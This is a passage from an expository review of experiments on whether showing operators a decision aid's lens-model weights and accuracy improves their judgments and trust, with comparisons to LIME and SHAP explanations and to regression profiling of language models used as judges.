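An aid's accuracy record can help her decide whether its weights are worth learning from. When C is zero, achievement equals matching multiplied by two numbers that are never greater than one, so matching is at least as high as any positive achievement. In that case, an aid with an achievement of 0.86 must have a matching of at least 0.86.

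But high matching doesn't guarantee that the aid's individual weights are right. According to Holzworth, Castellan showed in a 1992 paper that matching values are often skewed towards the high end. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of this problem in their data, possibly because many of the experiments used a few uncorrelated cues.

Aircraft cues are often correlated. On the training range described earlier, fast aircraft usually fly low. Suppose an aid swaps the true weights of speed and altitude, giving speed 10 and altitude 20, and correctly gives the third cue 5. Its matching would be 0.98 on the range, compared with 0.81 if the cues were uncorrelated. An officer who adopted its weights would do well with the range's usual traffic but would rate a fast, high aircraft 20 points too low.

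An analyst who has enough cases with known outcomes can avoid much of this problem by showing the true weights beside the aid's. The operator then has the task information that helped people in the experiments, and a standard for judging the aid. Students in the 1992 experiment gained nothing from seeing their own weights as well as task information, but they had no aid's estimate to correct. An operator who must correct an aid's estimate needs both sets of weights to know which way to adjust it.

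## Does showing operators an aid's weights and fit improve their judgments and trust?

In the most direct test, people who saw lens-model information about an aid judged better than people who didn't, and their trust followed the aid's quality more closely. Related experiments that explained an aid in other ways found smaller benefits or none. When people looked at the aid's estimate, they usually gained far more from it than from an explanation.

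### The aircraft identification experiment

Seong and Bisantz tested this question directly in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*. Participants identified aircraft with the help of an aid. The experimenters varied the aid's quality and whether participants received meta-information, the lens-model description of the aid. They compared how well participants judged and how much participants trusted the aid.

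Participants with meta-information performed significantly better than those without it. They could compensate for a poor aid, and their trust better matched its quality. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement in performance, but the abstract doesn't give the size of any effect. It also doesn't give the number of participants, the cues or the layout of the display.

The result for the poor aid is the most interesting, because an operator can compensate for a poor aid in two ways. The invented poor aid from the previous section gives distance far too much weight, and an operator who accepts its estimates has an achievement of 0.51. If she learns that the aid is inaccurate, she can ignore it and rely on her own judgments, which reach 0.58. If she sees its weights and knows what they should be, she can correct its estimates instead. Perfect corrections would raise her achievement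 to 0.90, the most that any weighted sum of those cues can achieve.

A plain warning that the aid is poor would be enough for the smaller gain, so the operator needs the weights only for the larger one. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* uses "meta-information" to cover both an aid's judgment policy and its performance. An experiment that gives some people both kinds of information and others neither can't show which kind helped.

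### Trust that follows the aid's quality

Seong and Bisantz treated calibrated trust as an outcome in its own right. Measuring it takes at least two aids of different quality, because a display that raises trust in a good aid may also raise trust in a bad one. Suppose operators rate their trust from 1 to 7. Without meta-information they give both a good aid and a poor aid a 5, and with it they give the good aid a 6 and the poor one a 3. The operators are now much better calibrated, but their average trust has fallen from 5 to 4.5, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the meta-information had damaged trust.

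This kind of calibration concerns the aid as a whole. An officer who trusts a good aid equally for every aircraft is well calibrated by this measure but doesn't know which of its estimates to doubt. Weights can help her with a particular aircraft if she knows that one of the readings is suspect. Otherwise she needs to know the conditions in which the aid goes wrong, and a later experiment tested a display of this information.

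### How people learn about an automated judge

The engineers Ellen Bass and Amy Pritchett developed human-automated judge learning, a method for studying how a person works with an automated judge. Bass explains in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2002* (2002) that it adapts a procedure from the 1960s and 1970s for studying how two people learn about each other's judgments.

The method has three phases. In the training phase, the person learns to make the judgment without seeing the automation's answers. In the interactive learning phase, she makes a judgment, sees the automation's, and then gives a revised judgment. In the prediction phase, she makes her own judgment and predicts the automation's.

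Most of the measures are correlations between pairs of these judgments. Conflict depends on how closely the person's first judgments agree with the automation's. Adaptation is the correlation between her revised judgments and the automation's, and compromise is the correlation between her first and revised judgments. The name "compromise" is confusing, because a low value means that she largely gave up her own view. In the prediction phase, actual similarity is the correlation between her judgments and the automation's. Assumed similarity is the correlation between her judgments and her predictions of the automation's, so it measures how similar she thinks they are.

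These measures could distinguish the two ways of compensating for a poor aid. If an operator ignores the aid, her first and revised judgments are identical and compromise is 1. If she corrects its estimates, her revised judgments differ from her first ones and are more accurate.

In *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, Bass and Pritchett (2002) tried the method on a simplified air traffic task in which participants estimated how likely two aircraft were to come too close. The experiment crossed a training change concerning noise in the sensor readings with a display change that added information about the automation's judgment strategy (*Human-Automated Judge Learning*, 2008).

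The strategy display affected conflict and compromise. Neither effect is an improvement in itself, because a person can have little conflict with an aid by copying its mistakes. Participants learned from the automation over time, and those who judged better by themselves were better at predicting its judgments. Men did better than women before seeing the automation's judgments, but not afterwards. The 2002 paper also reports, as a trend, that participants thought their judgments were closer to the automation's than they actually were.

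### Showing the strategy or showing the noise

In the 2013 display experiment by Bass and colleagues, 32 people did a similar air traffic task. They saw the automation's estimate either alone or with information about sensor noise, the automation's strategy, or both.

The strategy information consisted of intermediate results for the case on the screen. Participants saw where the two aircraft would be at their closest, how uncertain those positions were, and the protected zone around their own aircraft. They didn't see regression weights, so the experiment tests a different kind of explanation than Seong and Bisantz did.

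In a summary for the Brunswik Society, Bass and her colleagues report that people who saw the estimate plus the noise information, and people who saw all the information, made better revised judgments than people who saw only the estimate. Adding only the strategy to the estimate did not significantly improve judgments. Each display had only about eight users, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

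The design also gave strategy information little chance to help. The automation calculated the probability of a conflict from noisy readings, and the criterion was the same calculation without the noise. The automation's strategy was therefore exactly right, and all its errors came from the noise. Participants had reason to doubt particular estimates when they could see the noise, but the strategy contained nothing for them to correct. The result might have been reversed with an aid that weighted the cues badly, so the experiment doesn't contradict Seong and Bisantz's finding about poor aids.

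These are the average correlations across all four displays:

| Correlation between | Average |
|---|---|
| **While learning from the automation** | |
| First judgment and truth | 0.49 |
| Revised judgment and truth | 0.91 |
| Automation's judgment and truth | 0.94 |
| First and revised judgments (compromise) | 0.49 |
| Revised judgment and automation's (adaptation) | 0.93 |
| **While predicting the automation** | |
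| Own judgment and truth | 0.58 |
| Prediction and automation's judgment (predictive accuracy) | 0.54 |
| Own judgment and prediction (assumed similarity) | 0.90 |
| Own judgment and automation's (actual similarity) | 0.56 |

Seeing the automation's estimate raised achievement from 0.49 to 0.91. It also narrowed the differences between participants, as the lowest achievement rose from −0.16 to 0.66. This left little room for a better display to raise achievement further. Participants would have scored 0.94 by copying the automation every time, so on average their own judgment slightly lowered their achievement.

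Some of the participants' changes to the automation's estimates must have been in the right direction, though. If they had departed from the automation at random, an adaptation of 0.93 would have given them an achievement of about 0.87 (0.93 × 0.94), but they reached 0.91. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over people and sessions.

Participants' predictions showed that they had learned little about the automation itself. They expected it to judge much as they did, with an assumed similarity of 0.90, but the actual similarity was 0.56. Their predictions matched the automation's judgments at 0.54, so they would have done at least as well by repeating their own judgments. None of the displays significantly changed this. An officer who makes the same mistake might expect an aid to discount a doubtful altitude reading because she would discount it herself.

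Leigh Baumgart, one of the researchers on that experiment, studied two other tasks in *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction*. One was an air traffic task, and in the other people judged the quality of care for patients with high blood pressure. In both, displays that helped people understand the cues led to higher achievement than displays that only helped them perceive the cues. Most of the gain came from greater consistency, and little from better knowledge of the task.

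The same could be true of Seong and Bisantz's participants. A list of weights might improve an operator's judgments by giving her a rule to apply consistently, even if she learns nothing new about aircraft. Until the weights were wrong, it would be hard to distinguish this benefit from the benefit of real understanding.

### When people don't consult the aid

Explaining an aid can't do much for people who ignore it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe an equation for diagnosing heart disease that performed very well in an emergency room while doctors had to use it. When it became optional, they used it for only 2.8 per cent of patients.

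To study this in the laboratory, Sieck and Arkes asked people to imagine they were attorneys predicting jurors' opinions. The "jurors" were real people who had answered a 1993 American survey. For each one, participants saw five cues: age, political party, whether the person drank alcohol, attendance at religious services and opinion of premarital sex. They then guessed whether the person favoured letting terminally ill patients end their own lives.

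Some participants could click a button to see a statistical equation's answer and the probability that it was right. They read in the instructions that the equation had been right for 77 per cent of the people in the data used to build it, and might do slightly worse with new people. On new cases, it was right 74 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 people for practice and then another 60 as a test. During the test, students with the button clicked it for 43 per cent of cases, or 30 per cent if they had learned the outcomes during practice. Students with the button were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for students without it. Using only the opinion of premarital sex would have given the right answer for 70 per cent of the new cases.

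The students overestimated their accuracy most in the cases where they disagreed with the equation. Those who had not been told the outcomes thought they had been right in 61 per cent of these cases, and those who had been told thought 49 per cent. Both groups had actually been right in about a quarter.

Their confidence may explain why the 77 per cent figure didn't impress them. On average, they gave their own answers about a 76 per cent chance of being right, so the equation would have seemed no better than they were. Knowing an aid's accuracy doesn't help an operator decide when to defer to it unless she also has a realistic idea of her own accuracy.

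That idea was hard to correct. In the second experiment, with 148 paid participants, a graph comparing people's confidence with their accuracy had no detectable effect. Asking them occasionally whether they had been right when they disagreed with the equation made them consult it more. But the question also encouraged them to look at the equation during practice, so they may have consulted it more just because they had got used to it.

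In their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the graph harder to ignore. After 60 practice judgments, half of the 75 students had to enter their average confidence and accuracy from memory and work out how far to adjust their confidence. This exercise told them nothing about the equation. All the students then got the button. Those who had done the exercise clicked it for 68 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the others, and their judgments were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent.

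No one in these experiments saw the equation's weights, so the results don't show whether seeing them would have encouraged people to use it. Statistics might put some people off. In the first experiment, students with a more positive attitude to statistics consulted the equation more (a correlation of 0.54), although the relation was weaker in the other two experiments.

Unlike these students, an officer whose screen always shows the aid's estimate can't avoid seeing it, but she can still overrule it too often. Showing her own track record beside the aid's might do more to prevent that than describing the aid further.

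### Effects on trust, satisfaction and accuracy

Explaining an aid can change people's opinion of it without making their judgments more accurate, so experiments need to measure both. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (Oduor, 2006), participants tried to keep a simulated city's population healthy by adding hospitals, housing and businesses. An aid with either high or low reliability made suggestions. Some participants saw the aid's algorithm as text, some saw it as a diagram, and others didn't see it.

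Seeing the algorithm in either format affected people's trust in the aid, as did how reliable they thought it was. Oduor reports that both also directly affected performance. An algorithm describes an aid from the inside, so the result doesn't transfer directly to weights estimated from outside.

The trust questionnaire covered how understandable, reliable and competent the aid seemed, as well as people's faith in it and attachment to it. An explanation could raise some of these scores just by making the aid easier to follow. Judging calibration requires knowing whether the explanation widened the gap in trust between the reliable aid and the unreliable one, which an overall effect on trust doesn't show.

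Satisfaction is an even poorer guide. Huguenard and Ballou (2001), in *You May Feel Better Off Than You Are*, gave 123 students a simulated mail-sorting job with 1,008 trays to sort before their deadlines. One group received suggestions about what to sort next, a second saw after each decision how well it fitted the rule they had learned, and a third received neither.

| Support | Trays that missed the deadline | Satisfaction (1 to 7) |
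|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 73 | 5.25 |
| Feedback on each decision | 99 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 98 | 4.48 |

The students who received feedback were about as satisfied as those who received suggestions, but they sorted no better than those who received neither. The feedback described the students' own decisions, so it is more similar to the cognitive information in the previous section than to a description of an aid.

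Other experiments explained an aid's recommendations without using lens-model statistics. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to find a hostile ship and identify what it was doing. An explanation of the aid's reasoning didn't improve their accuracy, even though their response times showed that they had processed it. They may have hardly needed it, since they identified the ship's behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time when they picked the right ship. Keeping track of earlier moves may also have left them too little attention for the explanation.

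In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effects of recommendations and additional information separately in a task with uncrewed vehicles. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Additional information improved decisions only when people also had a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help more without one. More information also raised trust and lowered reported workload. These results are mildly encouraging for showing weights, which an operator would see together with the aid's estimate.

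Telling people what kind of errors an aid tends to make may change how they use it without helping them distinguish one case from another. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants looked for targets with an automated system that made either few or many false alarms. Telling one group about this tendency changed how readily they reported a target, but it didn't significantly affect how well they distinguished targets from other objects.

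A shift of this kind could still help an officer. If she learns that the aid often raises false alarms, she can demand more evidence before she calls an aircraft hostile, which may save an airliner. But she will also miss more attackers unless something else helps her tell them from airliners.

Experts may respond differently from students, but there is little evidence about them. In *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent* (1997), ten experts diagnosed faults in industrial machinery with a computer's help. Task information had no effect on their performance or mental effort, though ten people are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

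### How far the results apply

The evidence that lens-model information about an aid improves people's judgments depends heavily on Seong and Bisantz's experiment. The air traffic experiments were based on the same theory but used a different kind of explanation of the automation. The researchers are also closely connected. Baumgart worked with Bass, and Pritchett had earlier worked with Bisantz to compare human judgments with those of alerting systems. A result from an unconnected laboratory would therefore add more evidence than another from the same group.

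The tasks were simulations in which the experimenters knew the correct answers and mistakes had no serious consequences. On a ship, an officer may hesitate to overrule an aid because she will have to justify the decision if she is wrong, or hesitate to follow it because she is responsible for the result. Either concern could affect her decision more than a display of the aid's weights and fit. She would also use the aid for months, long enough to learn some of its tendencies without a display, or to stop reading the display if she had one.

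The number of cues matters too. Sieck and Arkes used five, and Baumgart's air traffic task relied on headings and speeds. An operator can keep a few weights in mind while looking at an aircraft, but success with so few cues wouldn't show that she could use a display with twenty.

Most of these experiments compare people who have an explanation with people who don't. A buyer also needs to know whether people with the explanation do better than the aid alone. In the 2013 air traffic experiment, they did not do better on average, and Sieck and Arkes's participants did worse than the equation.

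There is also little evidence about aids that depart strongly from a weighted sum. Even Sieck and Arkes's equation would have been awkward to explain, because it includes terms that multiply drinking by party and by religious attendance. The separate weight for party is −0.26, where a negative sign means that people who lean more Republican are less likely to favour the right to die. The equation adds to this 0.30 times a code for drinking, which is 1 for drinkers and 2 for abstainers, so the full effect of party is +0.04 for drinkers and +0.34 for abstainers. Religious attendance has a separate weight of +0.21, but its full effect is −0.06 for drinkers and −0.33 for abstainers. If Sieck and Arkes had shown the separate weights as bars, the bars for both cues would have pointed the wrong way for every juror.

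## How does it compare with the explanations now given for machine-learning models?

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable, also tell people how much each input counts. One of their standard methods, the global surrogate, is the same calculation as the linear summary. Two others, LIME and SHAP, explain one output at a time. In experiments, such explanations have sometimes helped people predict what a system will do but have rarely made people's final judgments more accurate.

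### Surrogates, LIME and SHAP

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The analyst chooses the simple model g that minimises the sum of [f(x) − g(x)]², where f(x) is the complicated model's output for inputs x. If g is a weighted sum of the cues, it is the linear summary, and its "fidelity" is the linear fit. A surrogate can also take other forms, such as a decision tree, which is a branching set of if-then rules. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) described the same neural networks with both regression weights and decision trees.

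LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a similar equation around a single case. The software makes altered copies of the case and runs the model on them. It gives each copy z an importance π(z), which is smaller for copies that differ more from the original. It then fits the equation by minimising the sum of π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]², where f(z) is the model's output and g(z) is the equation's. The resulting weights describe how the model treats cases like this one. Someone has to choose how fast π shrinks, and that choice affects the weights. The software usually alters the copies at random, so the weights can also change from one run to the next.

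SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes one output and divides its difference from an average output among the cues. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing what a group earns among its members. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the share of cue i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

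Here d is the number of cues, and the sum runs over every set S of cues that leaves out cue i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the cues in S have this case's values and the other cues vary over a background set of cases. The sum gives the change in this average when cue i is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the cues one at a time. LMG also averages over every order, but it is a method for dividing R² among the cues, whereas SHAP divides a single output.

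Three cues give only eight sets to evaluate, but 30 give more than a billion. A version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the shares by running a weighted regression on a sample of the sets.

### The example aid under each method

The example aid's rule is 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃ + 10x₁x₂, where the cues are speed, altitude and distance. It gives a fast, low, near aircraft an estimate of 95. If all eight combinations of cue values serve as the background, the average estimate is 50, and SHAP divides the 45-point difference among the cues. Revealing speed before altitude raises the average by 20 points, from 50 to 70. Revealing it after altitude raises the average by 30 points, from 60 to 90. Speed gets the mean of these two increases, 25 points. In the same way, altitude gets 15 and distance gets 5.

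For a slow, low, near aircraft, the estimate is 35, and SHAP gives −25 for speed, 5 for altitude and 5 for distance. Altitude has no effect on this aid's estimates for slow aircraft, but it gets 5 points because SHAP averages over every order in which the cues can be added. In half of those orders, altitude is added before speed, and a low altitude raises the average estimate when the speed is unknown.

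The next table compares the methods for both aircraft. For LIME, all eight combinations serve as copies, and each copy's weight is multiplied by one quarter for every cue on which it differs from the original. Each cell lists the results for speed, altitude and distance, in that order.

| Method | Fast, low, near (estimate 95) | Slow, low, near (estimate 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear summary: weights | 20, 10, 5 | 20, 10, 5 |
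| LIME: weights | 26, 16, 5 | 26, 4, 5 |
| SHAP: shares of the difference from 50 | 25, 15, 5 | −25, 5, 5 |
| Change in the estimate if only that reading flips | −60, −40, −10 | +60, 0, −10 |

For the slow aircraft, LIME gives altitude a weight of 4, which is too high but closer to the true weight of zero than the linear summary's. If each difference from the original made a copy count only a hundredth as much, the weight would fall to 0.2. If all copies counted equally, LIME would give the same result as the linear summary.

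SHAP's 5 is altitude's correct share of the difference between this aircraft's estimate and the average. But an officer with a faulty altitude sensor wants to know what the estimate would be if the reading were different, which the software can find by changing the reading and running the aid again. Comparing SHAP charts could mislead her. The estimate for a slow, high, near aircraft is also 35, but altitude's share is −5 instead of 5, so the two charts would suggest that altitude mattered.

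The shares also depend on the background. Altitude gets 0 if the slow, low, near aircraft is compared with a single slow, high, far one, and 20 if it is compared with a fast, high, far one. The shares add up to the correct estimate in every case. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in the missing cues.

One version, conditional SHAP, fills in unknown inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. Suppose an aid computes 50 + 20x₁ from speed alone, and an analyst applies conditional SHAP on the training range, where speed and altitude correlate at 0.8. For a fast, low aircraft, speed gets 12 points and altitude gets 8, although the aid doesn't use altitude. A version that ignores the correlation gives speed all 20 points. Conditional SHAP, like LMG, is therefore a poor guide to which sensor matters.

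Analysts often turn SHAP into a general description of a model by averaging the sizes of the shares over many cases. For the example aid, the averages over the eight combinations are 20, 10 and 5, the same as the raw weights. A chart of these averages would hide the combined effect of speed and altitude, as the linear summary does. It would also omit the direction of each effect and the warning that the three effects reproduce only 84 per cent of the variance.

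### What the other figures add

SHAP's shares always add up to the output, so the bars look equally complete whether the aid is simple or complicated. The linear summary can fail to match the aid's judgments, and its R² measures how well it fits them over a set of cases. LIME's equation also has an R² (0.92 for the slow aircraft above), but that R² applies only to the neighbourhood of that case.

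Repeatability matters for single-case explanations as well. The noisy twin, which adds random noise to a weighted sum, gives a fast, low, near aircraft 85 on average. Suppose noise lifts the estimate to 97 on one run, and the analyst has averaged the noise out of the background figures. SHAP has to divide the extra 12 points among the three cues, and it gives 4 to each. The shares become 24, 14 and 9 instead of 20, 10 and 5, so distance, the last of the three, looks almost twice as important as it is. An officer who knew how much the estimate varies between runs would have reason to distrust such details.

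None of the three methods uses the criterion, so any of them could explain a useless aid perfectly. Cognitive feedback in its full form shows the aid's accuracy beside its weights. Designers could add accuracy and repeatability to a SHAP chart too, but cognitive feedback treats them as part of the explanation.

Cognitive feedback is weak at explaining the judgment of a particular aircraft. An officer who wants to know why the slow, low, near aircraft got 35 would calculate 50 − 20 + 10 + 5 = 45 from the weights, whereas SHAP accounts for the actual 35. A display could reasonably offer general weights and accuracy for learning about the aid, and a rerun with one reading changed for questions about the present case.

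### Can people predict the system better?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested understanding by asking 340 people to predict a neural network's answers. Each participant saw six measurements of a wine or a mushroom and decided whether the network would classify it as "Type 1" or "Type 2". The neutral labels stopped people from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each participant received a surrogate's weights, its rules, or a mixture of the two. The explanation was on the screen in some trials and hidden in others, and participants learned the network's answer after each trial.

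Rules helped while people could see them. Participants predicted 78.7 per cent of the mushroom classifications correctly with the rules on the screen and 63.9 per cent with the rules hidden. For wine the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Showing the weights made no significant difference for either.

The researchers infer that people remember weights more easily than rules. This fits their finding that, with the explanations hidden, people who had learned weights predicted 72.3 per cent of the wine answers, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who had learned rules. But the experiment can't show how much participants learned from the weights, because they could also have learned from the network's answers, and nobody did the task without ever seeing an explanation.

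Which format worked better depended on the system. For mushrooms, where the relations were less linear, people looking at weights got 65.6 per cent right, 13 percentage points fewer than people looking at rules. The example aid would lead us to expect this, since a short set of rules can state that altitude matters only for fast aircraft, which a single weight can't do.

A second task was closer to the officer's question about a faulty sensor. Participants had to change one measurement to make the network give the other answer. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6 per cent of trials with weights and 26.8 per cent with rules, so even the group with weights failed in most trials. These results include only people who had shown they could read the display. The researchers had excluded another 300, almost half of those they tested, for failing questions about it.

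An earlier series of experiments found a clearer benefit from showing weights, but only when there were few. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. The weights were the model's actual rule, so they were necessarily accurate, unlike a surrogate's.

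In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight were worse at it than people who saw none. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

### Do their own judgments become more accurate?

Being able to predict an aid's judgments is useful to an officer only if it helps her judge aircraft. In the first apartment experiment, people who had the model's predictions estimated ordinary prices better than people who didn't, but seeing the weights made no meaningful difference. In the second, people who saw eight weights made larger errors than the other groups that had a model. On average, participants in both experiments would have made smaller errors by copying the model's price.

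Ahn and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated how likely it was that couples from a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a SHAP bar chart of the AI's general weights, and others saw a LIME chart for the couple being judged. Half of the groups learned what the couple had decided after each revision. The table shows how far the average error fell after people saw the AI's prediction.

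| Explanation | Outcomes not shown | Outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| General weights (SHAP) | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Weights for this couple (LIME) | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The groups with explanations improved slightly more, but explanations had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment. Most of the gain came from the prediction itself. Seeing the outcomes, which in effect showed participants the AI's track record, made them rely more on the AI in both experiments and significantly improved their accuracy in the first.

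Both of these studies used members of the public, who might use an explanation less well than an expert would. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included professional fraud analysts among their 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases in all. The cases covered suspicious payments, credit, income and health risks. Each person saw some cases with only the model's score and others with both the score and a SHAP chart.

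None of the eight versions of SHAP significantly changed accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for the best version runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The researchers also computed common quality scores for the explanations, such as how quickly the model's confidence falls when its most important inputs are removed. People didn't find explanations with better scores any clearer.

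Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, write that explanations have had mixed effects on performance across studies. They suggest that designers have focused too much on whether a person accepts or rejects a recommendation. In their study, 25 physicians thought aloud while deciding how to treat patients with sepsis. The physicians valued information that was relevant to the part of the decision they were working on and told them something new. By that standard, a fixed list of weights might interest an officer when she first uses an aid, but seldom afterwards.

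The null results don't contradict Seong and Bisantz's aircraft experiment, because lens-model information can include an aid's accuracy, while most of these experiments added only an account of the inputs. Experiments that reveal information in stages can help separate these effects. The first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this to measure what an explanation adds after people have seen the prediction.

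### Do people follow wrong advice more often?

An explanation could leave average accuracy unchanged and still make people worse at catching errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't adjust for the unusual combination, so its price was much too high. In each of the first two experiments, people who had seen the weights stayed closer to this price than people who hadn't.

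A plausible reason is that the weights took up their attention. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that such apartments were unusual almost eliminated the difference between the groups. People who saw weights also corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment, where everyone had estimated the prices before seeing the model. The final 2021 version of the study likewise attributes the problem to information overload. A warning about an unusual combination of readings may therefore help an officer more than the weights would.

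Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for a different cause. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer, and about half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was right exactly half the time, and participants got no feedback on their own accuracy or the AI's. On average, people switched from wrong to right 0.6 times and from right to wrong 1.0 times, so seeing the AI's answers made them less accurate overall.

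People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude switched to wrong answers more often. But among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. The researchers conclude that explanations help people spot errors but also encourage them to rely on the AI.

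The evidence for this account is weaker than it first appears. Only seeing an explanation was assigned at random, not finding the AI transparent or competent. Participants also answered the questionnaire after the twelve cars, so those who had followed the AI's advice may have rated it highly to justify having done so. In the direct comparison, seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.105 with the number of wrong switches, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.03 to 0.24 for 200 people. Explanations may have increased reliance on wrong advice, but this experiment doesn't establish that they did.

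The AI's errors were also artificial. The original model was right 98 per cent of the time, and the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it fail. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), simple models also solved the task too well, so for the first round the researchers chose the AI's answers themselves, 11 out of 15 of them correct, and then devised explanations to fit them. Real errors may be harder to notice than planted ones, or they may come in patterns that a user could learn.

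There is firmer evidence that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. In the study of fraud analysts and other reviewers, three versions of SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half or slightly more. The abstract calls the increase consistent, but another version had almost no effect (an odds ratio of 1.02). An officer's confidence may determine whether she makes a radio call before acting.

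Changing when people see the advice may help more than changing the explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, and gave them suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, some had to click to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation at once, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A 30-second delay would also use half the time of an officer who has only a minute to decide.

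Telling people how accurate an aid is can make them rely on it more selectively. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants that an algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time and gave them training and feedback on their own performance. By themselves, people were typically right about 95 per cent of the time in the easy cases and about 52 per cent in the hard ones. They mostly ignored the algorithm in the easy cases and used it in the hard ones. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, cite this among several studies in which people took an algorithm's accuracy into account.

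The training and feedback may explain why these participants used the aid more sensibly than Sieck and Arkes's mock attorneys, who also knew how accurate their equation was. An officer would probably have to get that training and feedback in exercises.

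## Can the method explain language models that act as judges?

People use language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, to compare chatbots' answers, screen messages for harmful content and, in experiments, decide court and credit cases. An analyst can describe such a judge with regression weights, like any other judgment aid, but has more to decide before starting, and the weights apply to a narrower set of conditions.

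Suppose the officer's aid reads the radio operator's notes, such as "closing fast, low, no reply to two calls", instead of a speed, an altitude and a distance, and estimates the chance that the aircraft is hostile. The notes come without a list of cues, so the analyst has to define the cues. The aid may also give a different estimate when it reads the same notes again, and rewording its instructions may change how much each cue counts.

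### Turning text into cues

Analysts have the most control if they write the cases themselves. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software tools. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and each attribute was low, medium or high. The researchers therefore knew the value of every cue.

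To apply the method to real documents, an analyst first has to code their features. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, studied 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, code each case using a codebook of 45 yes-or-no features on matters such as delay and access to counsel. Analysts who use a model for coding should have people check a sample, because coding errors distort the weights.

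Qualities such as clarity are harder to mark as present or absent. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models which of two answers was better overall and, in separate requests, which had more of each of 87 attributes. For each model, they then fitted an equation to predict its overall choices from its own attribute judgments. One risk is that a model may rate an answer as clearer because it prefers that answer. But when they used one shared set of attribute judgments for all the models, the equations still predicted about 82 per cent of choices, and the weights still differed between models.

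### Running the cases

In their experiment, Freedman and Toni wrote 400 pairs of options in which each option was better on at least one attribute, so that every choice involved a trade-off. Each pair appeared in four prompts, which varied the order of the attributes and which option came first. Each model answered every prompt three times, giving 4,800 answers per topic. The researchers then fitted a separate logistic regression for each combination of topic, model and reasoning setting. The cues were the differences between the two options on each attribute, from −2 to 2 levels. On 100 new pairs, the regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices.

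The repeated runs help the analyst interpret the other 20 per cent by showing which choices change at random, as the noisy twin's did, since no equation can predict those. He can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, but the weights then describe the model only at that setting. Swapping the order of the options shows whether a model favours whichever comes first. Cao and colleagues left two of their 21 models out of one analysis because those models' attribute judgments depended so heavily on position.

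Fitted weights can be very stable under fixed conditions. When Cao and colleagues fitted each model's weights on separate halves of their 50,013 answer pairs, reliability ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Weights from different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. One version of Google's Gemma gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The researchers caution that such weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

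### Comparing a model with an organisation

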